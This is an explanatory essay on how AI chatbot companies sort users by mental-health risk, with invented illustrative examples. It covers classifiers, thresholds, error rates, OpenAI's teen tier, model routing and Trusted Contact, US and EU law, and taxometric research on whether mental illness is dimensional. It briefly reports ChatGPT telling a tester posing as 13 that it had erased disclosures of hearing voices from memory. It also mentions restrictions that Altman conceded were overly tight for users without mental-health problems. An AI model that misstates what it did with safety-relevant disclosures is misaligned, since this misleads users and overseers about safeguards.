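# Sorting chatbot users by mental-health risk when mental illness is a matter of degree

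## How a chatbot sorts users by risk

Companies that run AI chatbots have to decide how a chatbot should behave towards people it could harm, such as those who are thinking about suicide or losing touch with reality. They can apply the same rules to everyone, or sort users and apply stricter rules only to those who seem at risk. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported sorting in two posts on X in October 2025.

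In the earlier post, on 14 October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, he conceded that this had made it less useful and enjoyable to "many users who had no mental health problems". He said the company now had new tools and could safely relax the restrictions "in most cases". He also promised erotica for verified adults, which drew most of the anger. Fortune (2025) reported that he was answering his critics by Wednesday 15 October. In his reply, quoted at length in Futurism's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on OpenAI’s Foray Into Smut*, he wrote that OpenAI was not loosening any policy on mental health and would treat users in a mental-health crisis "very different from users who are not".

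One post relaxes restrictions and the other denies loosening anything, but the two are consistent if the strict rules still apply to people in crisis and no longer apply to most other adults. That would require OpenAI to tell the two groups apart during the conversation, mostly from what people type.

Altman had described users the same way that August. In a post covered in TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*, he wrote that most users can keep a clear line between reality and fiction, but "a small percentage cannot". Clinicians who spoke to the New York Times doubted that the group at risk was so small. According to the extract in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking, and the clinicians counted these people among the most vulnerable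 to a chatbot that keeps agreeing with them. Presumably many of them never mention this tendency to the chatbot.

A vulnerable user is a person who is more likely than most to be harmed by a given chatbot behaviour, with or without a diagnosis. A risk tier is a group of users or conversations that has its own set of chatbot rules. A binary gate is a policy with two tiers and one cut-off between them. Altman's posts describe a binary gate for adults.

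### From signal to tier

To sort a user by risk, a chatbot turns signals into a score and compares the score with a threshold. The result places the user in a tier, which changes what the chatbot does. Joan, an invented user, illustrates the process, and all her scores are invented too.

Joan, 41, has lost her job as a bookkeeper. At 11:20 one night she asks a chatbot to reword a letter to her landlord. An hour later she writes that she has hardly slept for weeks and that her sister would be better off without the worry. Then she asks for a short note telling her sister where the house papers are and what the cat eats.

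The company's software can use the latest message, earlier messages and facts about the account as signals. For example, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, its system for guessing whether an account belongs to someone under 18 may draw on the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how long the account has existed and the user's stated age. Length of use can also be a trigger by itself, as with the break reminders in long sessions mentioned in ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. These signals are weak evidence about anyone's mental health, since nurses on the night shift are awake after midnight just as Joan is.

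A classifier, a program that assigns items to categories, then turns the signals into a score. OpenAI offers developers a public one, and OpenAI's *Moderation* describes its output as a number from 0 to 1 for each of thirteen kinds of content. Three of these concern self-harm: content that promotes or depicts it, statements by speakers that they are harming themselves or intend to, and content that encourages self-harm or gives instructions for it. In principle, then, a novel's depiction of self-harm and a user's confession of it get different scores.

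A score of 0.9 for intent means that the model rates the text as very likely to express intent, not that the writer is in great danger. Somebody who states a passing thought plainly could well score higher than somebody in far worse trouble who only hints at it.

The classifier gives Joan's letter to the landlord a score of 0.02 and her remark about her sister 0.45. It gives the request for a note 0.05 when that message is its only input, and 0.78 when its input is the whole conversation.

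The threshold is the score above which a system acts. Joan's chatbot has a threshold of 0.70, so the note triggers it only if the software takes the earlier messages into account. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and the right choice depends on what happens after a flag. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, describe a detector, built at Microsoft, that looks for worrying replies by chatbots. Its first stage uses little computation, and its second uses more because a language model judges the flagged replies. For the first stage, they took the highest threshold that still caught at least 90% of the true examples in their development data. They could accept some false alarms at that stage because the language model would check every one. A company whose flags led straight to a phone call to the user's family would want a different threshold.

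Thresholds can also become outdated, because OpenAI keeps upgrading the model that produces its scores, and it warns developers that policies based on those scores may need recalibration. It also tells developers to treat the scores as signals for a policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

Many systems check a flag before acting on it. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete pipeline from the health company Sword Health. A lightweight classifier reads each new message and all the previous turns. If it flags possible risk, a slower model reasons about the message and tries to filter out metaphor, exaggeration and accounts of past episodes with no sign of present danger.

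Once a flag is upheld, Joan moves into the stricter tier, and the company needs a rule for how she gets out. OpenAI has such a rule for age. When its software mistakenly moves an adult's account into the teenage version of ChatGPT, the adult can show a selfie or a government ID to an outside verification firm to have the teen protections removed. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) reports OpenAI's statement that the chatbot defaults to the under-18 experience if the company cannot confidently confirm somebody's age. Even so, the investor Mark Cuban objected to the October announcement because he did not see how OpenAI could "age gate successfully enough", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

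Age is easier to check than mental-health risk, because a date of birth never changes and a passport proves it. Joan has no document to show that she is not in crisis tonight, and if she had one, it might be out of date by the weekend.

In the last step, the chatbot changes its behaviour. In the Sword Health pipeline, a confirmed flag adds a written safety protocol to the guidance for the model that writes the reply. That model should then ask about the risk, offer suitable crisis resources and follow up. Companies can also respond to a flag in other ways, such as routing sensitive chats to different models or, as in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), alerting, after human review, a person the user has nominated. Joan's chatbot simply asks her directly whether she is thinking about suicide and gives her the number of a crisis line before it helps with the note. She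 may say yes, or she may explain that she is going into hospital on Monday for a routine operation and that her sister is looking after the cat.

### A message, a conversation or a person

A company can attach the tier to Joan's message, to her conversation or to Joan. Altman's posts are about "users", which leaves this open.

Sorting messages one at a time is quick and requires the company to keep very little data about anyone, but it misses cases like the note. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says OpenAI changed ChatGPT partly because a request that looks ordinary alone can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. Areias and colleagues also observe that mental-health risk rarely shows in a single message.

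A whole conversation provides more evidence than a single message, and people agree more easily on how to label it. The psychologists who labelled transcripts for the Sword Health study generally agreed on whether a conversation contained risk, but they often disagreed about the turn where it began. A detector can therefore classify a conversation correctly and still be marked wrong about the message, partly because the experts themselves differ on which message it was. Accuracy figures for conversations and for messages are not directly comparable.

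Some risk shows only across several conversations, so OpenAI introduced what it calls safety summaries, short factual notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs. The company keeps them for a limited time. OpenAI says that ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, not as a general memory of the user. The summaries let one conversation affect how the chatbot handles the next, though they don't label the person.

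Labelling a user by risk has wider effects than labelling a conversation, because the label follows the user into conversations about other things. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, grouped users by their scores on questionnaires for depression, anxiety and loneliness, which it treated as approximate indicators of risk. It separately grouped conversations by what users discussed. The two groupings need not match. A severely depressed man may spend a week asking about his tax return, and a contented nurse may ask about suicide because of a patient. If the company sorts users, the man's tax questions fall under the strict rules, but if it sorts conversations, they fall under the ordinary rules and the nurse may be referred to a crisis line.

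If Joan opens a new chat the next morning to ask for a soup recipe, her risk tier carries over only if it is attached to her account rather than to the earlier conversation.

### Recognising, inferring and predicting

Software that "detects mental-health risk" might be doing any of three jobs, and they differ a good deal in difficulty.

A chatbot recognises expressed distress by reading what a person has written. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes this task when it refers to teaching the model to "better recognize distress". Joan, for example, has written that her sister would be better off without the worry, and a clinician who reads the transcript can say whether the software recognised her distress. The software can't recognise distress that a person conceals.

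Inferring an illness means concluding from a person's words that they have a condition they may never have mentioned. The transcript doesn't show whether Joan has depression or has had a terrible month. The proper check is a structured interview with a clinician, but researchers who build classifiers from online text seldom have one. In *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, Shani and Stade (2025) criticise the substitutes. Some studies count people as depressed because they belong to a depression forum or say online that they have the illness, and these labels agree poorly with outside evidence. Questionnaires are better, but some depression questionnaires may measure general distress or anxiety instead. A classifier trained on labels like these learns to reproduce them, even if its makers say it detects depression. Shani and Stade also object to yes-or-no labels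 because most of these conditions are dimensional, meaning that they vary by degree with no natural boundary between ill and well.

Medicine already separates predicting an act from diagnosing a condition. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate whether a condition is present, from prognostic models, which estimate whether an outcome will occur later. To test a forecast that Joan will attempt suicide, someone must find out what happened to her, and this information often won't be in the chat logs. If the chatbot's intervention prevents the attempt, the forecast will also look like a false alarm in the records.

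Altman's phrases involve all three jobs. Users who are "having mental health crises" may be recognisable if they say so. A company would have to infer which users have "no mental health problems", and a user's silence about illness is poor evidence that there is none. In his August post, he worried about users who are "prone to delusion", which is closer to a prediction. Success at recognising crises would not necessarily show that a system can do the other two jobs.

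Akpinar and colleagues assess the chatbot instead of the user. Their detector scores the chatbot's replies for eight behaviours, including claiming to have emotions and presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships. They argue that a monitoring system cannot see enough to judge whether a conversation harms someone, because harm depends on the person's circumstances and may emerge only over many exchanges. They do not treat any single detection as proof of harm. A company can observe and change the chatbot's behaviour, but this approach does not identify which users need different treatment.

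### Counting the errors

Suppose a company checks its detector on 1,000 conversations that clinicians have already read to decide which show a crisis. All the counts are illustrative.

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all conversations in which the condition is present, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The detector misses the other 20, which are called false negatives. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the detector does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. It wrongly flags the other 90, which are called false positives.

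To judge how far to trust a flag, the company needs another figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged conversations that are true cases. Here it is 80 of 170, or 47%, so more than half of the detector's flags are wrong, even though it catches four crises in five.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the company lowers it, the detector might catch 95 of the 100 crises but also flag 270 of the 900 other conversations. Sensitivity rises to 95%, specificity falls to 70%, and only 95 of 365 flags, about 26%, are correct. This last figure, the positive predictive value, also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all conversations that involve a crisis. The same detector can therefore have a much higher positive predictive value in a clinic's chatbot than in a general one, where OpenAI describes the cases that call for extra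 caution as rare.

Which conversations go in the "crisis" column also depends on who labels them and by what rule. The Sword Health study counted a conversation as risky if at least one psychologist saw a risk that called for action. A stricter rule would have moved some conversations into the other column. If Joan was planning her death, the flag on her conversation is a true positive. If she was packing for hospital, the right label is less clear. A clinician who reads only the transcript up to the note might still count it as a crisis, while one who talked to her on Monday would not.

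## What current products and laws use as the trigger

Altman described separating adults in a mental-health crisis from all other adults. Most of the tiers that chatbot companies had announced by the end of 2026 depend on things that are easier to establish, such as the user's apparent age, what they have just typed or what they chose in advance. American state laws on chatbots and suicide mostly depend on what the user types.

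### Estimated age

OpenAI originally specified one ideal behaviour for ChatGPT, whoever the user was, and later added protections for users it knew to be under 18, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). In January 2026 it also began using its age-prediction software to identify users under 18. On 18 August 2026 it relaunched these protections as ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safeguards and settings within ordinary ChatGPT rather than a separate app or model.

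ChatGPT automatically places users in its teen tier if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if the software estimates that they are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the tier has stricter safeguards on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence, and the chatbot should not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can block ChatGPT at certain hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, teenagers see no advertisements, although adults on the cheaper plans may.

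ChatGPT's account settings show users whether it treats them as under 18. OpenAI warns that a new prediction may move someone from the adult version to the teen version, even if they gave an adult date of birth at signup. That person gets an email and can contest the decision through Persona, an outside verification firm. Once Persona has confirmed someone's age, OpenAI stops predicting it, so the same mistake shouldn't happen again.

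The teen label normally ends at 18. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, the user and any linked parent get about a week's notice before the teen protections turn off and the parental link ends. If the software wrongly classifies a 16-year-old as an adult, only the 16-year-old can correct the error, because parents can't verify their child's age.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, tested the new tier and in October 2026 rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. The Youth AI Safety Institute's report on the test, *ChatGPT for Teens*, covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the August launch.

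To test the age sorting, the testers opened several accounts with a stated age of 19 and then wrote as young teenagers. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts about subjects such as summer camp, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and they sometimes said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT repeated that age in its replies, but the system that assigns tiers never moved the accounts into the teen tier.

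Seven days may be too short for software that relies partly on patterns of use over time, and OpenAI has since said that it strengthened its age prediction. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated policy of defaulting to the teen version when it is unsure of a user's age, since a user saying she is 13 is surely a reason to be unsure.

The testers also found that the teen tier did not reliably provide the promised protections. They created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each one to a parent's account, and disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for a few minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. Only four alerts arrived during weeks of other testing on accounts with a long history of such conversations, and one of them came three days after the first serious disclosure. The Institute infers that alerts depend on an account's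 history, not on how serious a single disclosure is.

Four alerts are weak evidence for that conclusion. OpenAI also told the Institute that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. Some of the test accounts were newer than that, but others were older, and the Institute stood by its interpretation.

Child psychiatrists had marked 201 of the test prompts in advance as needing a crisis resource. The share of ChatGPT's replies to these prompts that pointed to a hotline or to professional or medical help fell from 77% before the launch to 74% after it, so 26% of replies lacked such a referral even with a correct age label. The share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, although advice to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the teen settings did not necessarily cause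 the drops.

An age gate can also unlock features for adults, and the erotica that Altman promised in October 2025 would have depended on one. OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" that December, postponed it to early 2026 and then shelved it indefinitely in March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which drew on reporting by the Financial Times. Engineers had trouble filtering out illegal scenarios, and some investors saw little to gain. In internal tests the age prediction was wrong about 10% of the time, but that figure doesn't separate adults mistaken for minors from minors mistaken for adults, which is the dangerous error for such a product.

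OpenAI's advisers had a different objection, warning that sexually explicit chats could lead to unhealthy emotional attachments with serious consequences for mental health. Perfect age checks would not have addressed this concern, since adults form such attachments too. OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects before making a decision.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced some limits for users of every age, but these concern violence, not mental health. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and will not reconstruct them, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". The same announcement included a rule based on age, under which teenagers will get no practical information about weapons or security systems even if they show no violent intent. Under another rule, based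 on content, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which somebody seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. OpenAI therefore picks a trigger for each kind of harm instead of using one sorting policy.

### What the user types

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router, software that sends some messages to a different model from the one the user picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The new model would be either a version of GPT-5 built for such topics or a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The router decided message by message, and the switch was temporary.

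Many sensitive and emotional topics, such as a divorce or the death of a dog, are not crises. A month later, OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) gave signs of acute distress as its example of what triggered rerouting. The router also now used GPT-5 Instant, which replied faster, for users who had selected a model without extended reasoning or had left the choice to ChatGPT.

TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that many subscribers were angry because they could not turn the routing off and could not easily tell when a switch had happened. Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but that helps only users who already suspect a switch. Users who thought the router had misclassified them had no equivalent of the Persona check. The label expired quickly, so one mistake affected one reply, but somebody who spent an evening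 writing about a dead parent might have been rerouted repeatedly.

OpenAI also uses classifiers to automatically block chatbot replies that go against its safety training. In August 2025, it said this blocking was stricter for minors and for people who were not logged in. OpenAI knows very little about logged-out users, and in this case it treats the lack of information as a reason for more caution.

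Other companies use self-harm detection mainly to show users where to get help. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that a small model scans active conversations on Claude.ai, its chatbot's website, for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction that centres on suicide or self-harm. When the model finds either, a banner offers the user helplines for their country. Google said in April 2026 that its Gemini chatbot would offer a one-touch link to a crisis line if a conversation suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, and would keep the link visible for the rest of the conversation. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, announced a simpler trigger in October 2024, in which certain phrases about suicide or self-harm bring up a message with the number of a suicide lifeline.

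In all three products, the user can see the measure and ignore it. A novelist who gets Anthropic's banner while writing a sad chapter loses only some screen space, which is probably why Anthropic can include fiction in the trigger. Character.AI is far stricter about age, and since November 2025 it has barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters.

When a detector relies on what a user writes, the user may be able to cancel the result by taking it back. In one of the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, a tester using a 13-year-old's account described three days without sleep and hearing voices, then said it had all been a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult. A teenager who is ill and afraid of being found out can contest a flag this way as easily as one who was joking.

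OpenAI's response to a serious flag also depends on who is in danger. In August 2025 it said that human reviewers could tell the police about an imminent threat to other people, but that it was not reporting self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. At the time, it was still considering whether ChatGPT should contact someone the user had chosen.

### A choice made in advance

That idea became Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to introduce for adults on 7 May 2026. Suppose Joan had set it up that spring and nominated her sister in her settings. OpenAI allows one contact, who must also be an adult. Her sister would have received an invitation explaining the role and had a week to accept it. The feature does nothing until the contact accepts, and a user whose contact declines can nominate someone else.

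Months later, automated monitoring detects that Joan may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern. ChatGPT tells Joan that it may notify her sister. It also encourages her to contact her sister herself and suggests ways to start the conversation.

A small team of trained people then reviews the situation. If they agree that the concern may be serious, ChatGPT sends the sister a short notice by email, text message or the app. The notice gives only the general reason, that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, and asks her to check in with Joan. It links to advice on difficult conversations but includes no details or transcript of the chat. OpenAI says that a person reviews every notice before it goes out and that it tries to finish each review in under an hour.

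Joan agreed to the arrangement months earlier, and on the night she hears about the possible notice before her sister does. If she is only packing for a routine operation, she can call her sister and explain. OpenAI's announcement does not describe any way for her to explain this to the reviewers. She can remove her sister from the settings at any time, and her sister can withdraw, but the announcement does not specify whether either step would stop a review that has already begun.

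Trusted Contact involves two labels. Joan gives herself the first by enrolling, and it lasts until she or her sister ends the arrangement. The monitoring system applies the second to a particular conversation. An adult who never enrolled would not trigger this kind of notice, however alarming the conversation. ChatGPT should still direct them to a crisis line. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

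Adults can also ask for gentler content. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, the setting makes the chatbot more cautious about subjects such as graphic violence, romantic roleplay and unhealthy dieting. It is on by default for teenagers, who can't switch it off themselves, and it turns off automatically when an account leaves the teen tier. Any adult can turn it on, although the change may affect only new conversations. A woman recovering from an eating disorder could use it without telling OpenAI about her disorder. The setting works without any estimate of the user's mental health, but it doesn't help adults who don't know about it or don't think they need it.

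### What the law requires

California's SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across many interactions. The definition excludes bots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service. It may well include a general assistant like ChatGPT, because people use such assistants for companionship.

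Under SB 243, an operator may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", and the operator must publish the details on its website. What the user expresses triggers the referral, and no diagnosis or estimate of the user's general vulnerability is needed. The statute does not require the operator to attach a lasting label to the account.

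The statute does create a tier for minors. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Because these duties depend on what the operator "knows", SB 243 does not itself require a company to estimate ages as OpenAI does. It is arguable whether an operator knows a user's age when the user has told the chatbot, as the test accounts did when they told ChatGPT they were 13. If the chatbot repeats the age in its reply, a court might well decide that the operator knew it.

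From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and what procedures they have for responding to suicidal ideation. The reports must not contain personal information about users. Operators have to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, but the statute sets no minimum sensitivity. The state also can't tell from the number of referrals how many users expressed suicidal thoughts and received no referral. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

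New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. It covers AI systems that simulate a sustained human relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer the user to a crisis service when they detect one. They must also remind all users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Because this reminder isn't limited to known minors, as California's is, operators don't have to sort users to provide it.

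Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546, both passed in 2026 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also require companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators can meet this kind of requirement with a detector that reads messages or conversations, without classifying the person who wrote them.

Some laws require companies to sort people by age, but none of these laws requires them to sort adults by mental health. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, users in some places have to verify their age to keep using ChatGPT, and in Italy they do so through Persona.

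European law makes that kind of sorting difficult. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits companies from processing data about a person's physical or mental health unless an exception applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 also protects data from which somebody could infer a sensitive fact. That case concerned Lithuanian officials who had to name their partners in public declarations, which could reveal their sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct.

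If a company gave Joan's account a lasting label of "suicide risk", that label would therefore probably count as health data, even if it was wrong and she was only going into hospital for a routine operation.

Article 9 of the GDPR also applies to detecting a crisis in a single message, since a user who writes about her depression has already supplied health data. The company therefore needs an exception. One exception covers protecting a person's vital interests, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent, and somebody typing to a chatbot usually is capable. Another is explicit consent, which a company can easily request when a user signs up for something like Trusted Contact, but less easily when it scores everybody in the background. The GDPR also requires companies to collect no more data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary, so a flag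 that is deleted with the conversation is easier to defend than a permanent label.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. The Act's preamble refers to an EU definition of disability that includes long-term mental impairments. That definition probably covers someone who has lived with schizophrenia for twenty years, but it may not cover someone whose first crisis began a few days ago.

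Article 5 doesn't require a company to identify vulnerable users in order to avoid exploiting them, because the company can comply by removing the exploitative behaviour for everybody. If it labels vulnerable users and leaves the behaviour in place for the rest, it will have to defend itself over every vulnerable person the detector missed. It would also find it hard to claim that it didn't know the labelled users were vulnerable.

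## Why mental illness has no natural cut-off

A company that sorts adults by mental health has to draw a line between the people who get the strict rules and everybody else. If depression is dimensional, meaning that it varies by degree, the company has to choose where to put that line. It could try to discover the line only if depression were a condition that people either have or lack, like pregnancy.

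### Searching for a boundary

The main statistical test is taxometric analysis, which the American psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed in the 1970s. They first used it to test Meehl's idea that some people belong to a distinct group vulnerable to schizophrenia. Meehl called such a real category a taxon. Nobody knows in advance who belongs to a suspected taxon, so researchers check whether symptoms occur together in the patterns that a hidden group would produce.

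One procedure, called MAMBAC (mean above minus below a cut), needs only two symptoms. Suppose a researcher has scores for sleeplessness and hopelessness from 2,000 people. She lines them up from the best sleepers to the worst, makes a cut near the start of the line, and works out how much more hopeless the people above the cut are, on average, than the people below it. Then she moves the cut along and repeats the calculation. If the people fall into a depressed group and a well group, a graph of the differences peaks where the cut falls between the groups. If both symptoms simply rise with severity, no cut separates people especially well, and the graph usually dips in the middle.

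A related procedure, MAXCOV, uses three symptoms and measures how strongly two of them are associated at each level of the third. Sleeplessness and hopelessness, for example, should be almost unrelated within a group of well people or within a group of depressed people. In a mixture of the two groups they are associated, because the depressed people tend to have both. The association should therefore be strongest at the level of the third symptom where the groups are about equally mixed. On a continuous scale, there should be no such peak.

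Early researchers judged such graphs by eye, which was risky because most people report few symptoms, and lopsided data can make a graph misleading. In 2007 John Ruscio and colleagues introduced a better check, in which the researcher simulates two sets of data that resemble the real data, one with a hidden category and one without, and measures which produces the more similar graph. The result is an index from 0 to 1. A value below 0.45 favours a dimension, a value above 0.55 favours a category, and anything in between is ambiguous. In tests on simulated data with known answers, the average index from several procedures was correct 99.4% of the time.

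*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of this research. It covered 279 articles with 502 findings, each about one characteristic in one sample. The main analysis used the 317 findings that included the index. Of these, 240 favoured a dimension, 53 favoured a category and 24 were ambiguous. The average index was 0.40.

They also divided the findings into 17 areas. Mood, anxiety and personality disorders were clearly dimensional. No area was clearly categorical, although the averages for eating disorders, childhood disorders and substance use were too close to 0.5 to tell. Mental disorders together scored 0.42, and normal variation, such as differences in personality, scored 0.36. The difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a boundary around mental illness was hardly stronger than the evidence for one between shy and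 outgoing people.

Rare categories are harder to detect, so the method might have missed some. If it did, samples of patients should have favoured categories more than samples of the general public, because the patient samples contain many more ill people. Haslam and colleagues found almost no difference, with an average of 0.401 for patients and 0.410 for the public.

Using the index made a much bigger difference. Of the 185 findings obtained without it, 58% supported a category, compared with 17% of those obtained with it. The contrast is sharpest for schizotypy, a set of traits related to schizophrenia that includes magical thinking and odd perceptions. Without the index, 29 of 33 findings supported a category, compared with only 1 of 11 with it. Schizotypy, Meehl's original candidate for a category, therefore now looks like a matter of degree.

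### Where a boundary is most plausible

Haslam and colleagues still listed six possible psychological categories: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of uncontrolled anger), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and pedophilia. To make the list, each needed supporting findings from at least two research groups, and more findings for it than against. This standard was lenient, and five of the six had only one replication.

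The evidence that autism is a distinct category now looks weaker. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 taxometric studies of conditions that begin in childhood. All five studies that tested whether ADHD is a distinct category found that it is a matter of degree. Most of the studies of autism did find a category, but all of them combined people from different sources in a way that can create a false one, for example by adding diagnosed patients to a sample of the general public.

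To show how serious this problem is, the reviewers simulated a trait that varied smoothly, with no categories. They took 1,000 people from the simulated population, added 1,000 from the top 1%, and ran the taxometric tests. Over 1,000 repetitions, the index had a median of 0.88 and never fell below 0.80, which would normally be strong evidence of a category. When they drew all 2,000 people from the general population, the median fell to 0.47. This correctly leans towards a dimension but officially counts as ambiguous, so the method does not always identify a dimension clearly, even without the added extreme cases.

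A chatbot company could make the same mistake with its own data. If its engineers combine crisis-line transcripts with ordinary requests for recipes and code, the two sets will look like different kinds of conversation, partly because the engineers left out most of the conversations in between.

Suicide risk is the most important condition here that might have a natural boundary, because that boundary would suggest where to put a binary gate. In 2017 Tracy Witte and colleagues concluded that people at high risk differ in kind from those at low risk. They did not establish whether being in the high-risk group predicts later suicidal behaviour, according to MSRC's *Individuals at high risk for suicide are categorically distinct*, a summary from an American military research consortium. *Further evidence that suicide risk is categorical* (Rufino and Marcus, 2018) reported a similar category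 among long-term psychiatric inpatients.

Other researchers have disagreed. *Persistently ambiguous* (de Francisco Carvalho, Magarotto Machado and colleagues, 2026) tested suicidal thoughts in two non-clinical samples of 547 and 989 adults. The index was 0.46 in the first and 0.45 in the second, which favours neither answer.

One possible reason for the conflict is that thinking about suicide and moving towards an attempt have different structures. In *Sex Differences In the Latent Structure of Suicide Risk*, Park and Park (2026) tested the two separately in 1,052 outpatients with mood disorders at a hospital in Seoul. Both were dimensional among women. Among men, the results for suicidal thinking were ambiguous, but the signs of moving towards action, such as planning and past attempts, pointed to a category. The average index for these signs was 0.60, although one of the three procedures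 gave only 0.45.

Even if that category is real, its boundary would be a poor threshold for deciding when somebody needs to act. The category included an estimated 63% of the male patients, far too many for any measure meant for emergencies.

### Scales in place of diagnoses

American clinicians mostly diagnose with the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook, which treats each disorder as either present or absent. The best-known attempt to replace these diagnoses with scales is the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP). A consortium of researchers builds it from data on which symptoms tend to occur together.

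HiTOP has several levels, with individual symptoms at the bottom. *New diagnosis in psychiatry* (McGorry, Hickie and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 100 narrow dimensions above the symptoms, such as insomnia and suspiciousness, and six broad spectra above those. *Delineating and validating higher-order dimensions of psychopathology* lists the spectra as internalizing (depression and anxiety), somatoform (bodily complaints), detachment, thought disorder, antagonism and disinhibition. A patient gets a profile of scores, and clinicians can aim treatment at a single symptom or at a whole spectrum. Joan, who has hardly slept for weeks, would get a high score for insomnia whether or not she met the DSM's criteria for depression.

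HiTOP's builders largely assume that mental illness is dimensional, although their model is sometimes offered as proof of it. They rely on factor analysis, which summarises the links between symptoms as a small number of scales and would produce scales even if patients fell into separate groups. Cluster analysis has the opposite fault of imposing groups on smooth data, as Toffalini and colleagues point out. *Dimensional diagnosis can improve theory building and testing in psychopathology research* (Conway, 2026) cites the meta-analysis by Haslam and colleagues to explain why HiTOP treats disorders as matters of degree. The case for a dimensional view therefore rests mostly on the taxometric evidence.

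Researchers also dispute HiTOP's details. Waldman (2023), in *Recommendations for adjudicating among alternative structural models of psychopathology*, considers the underlying structure of mental illness unresolved. *Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population* found a hierarchy that only partly matched HiTOP's, with broad and narrow factors at the same level. According to *New Developments in Psychiatric Classification*, there is no conclusive evidence that patients do better when clinicians use HiTOP.

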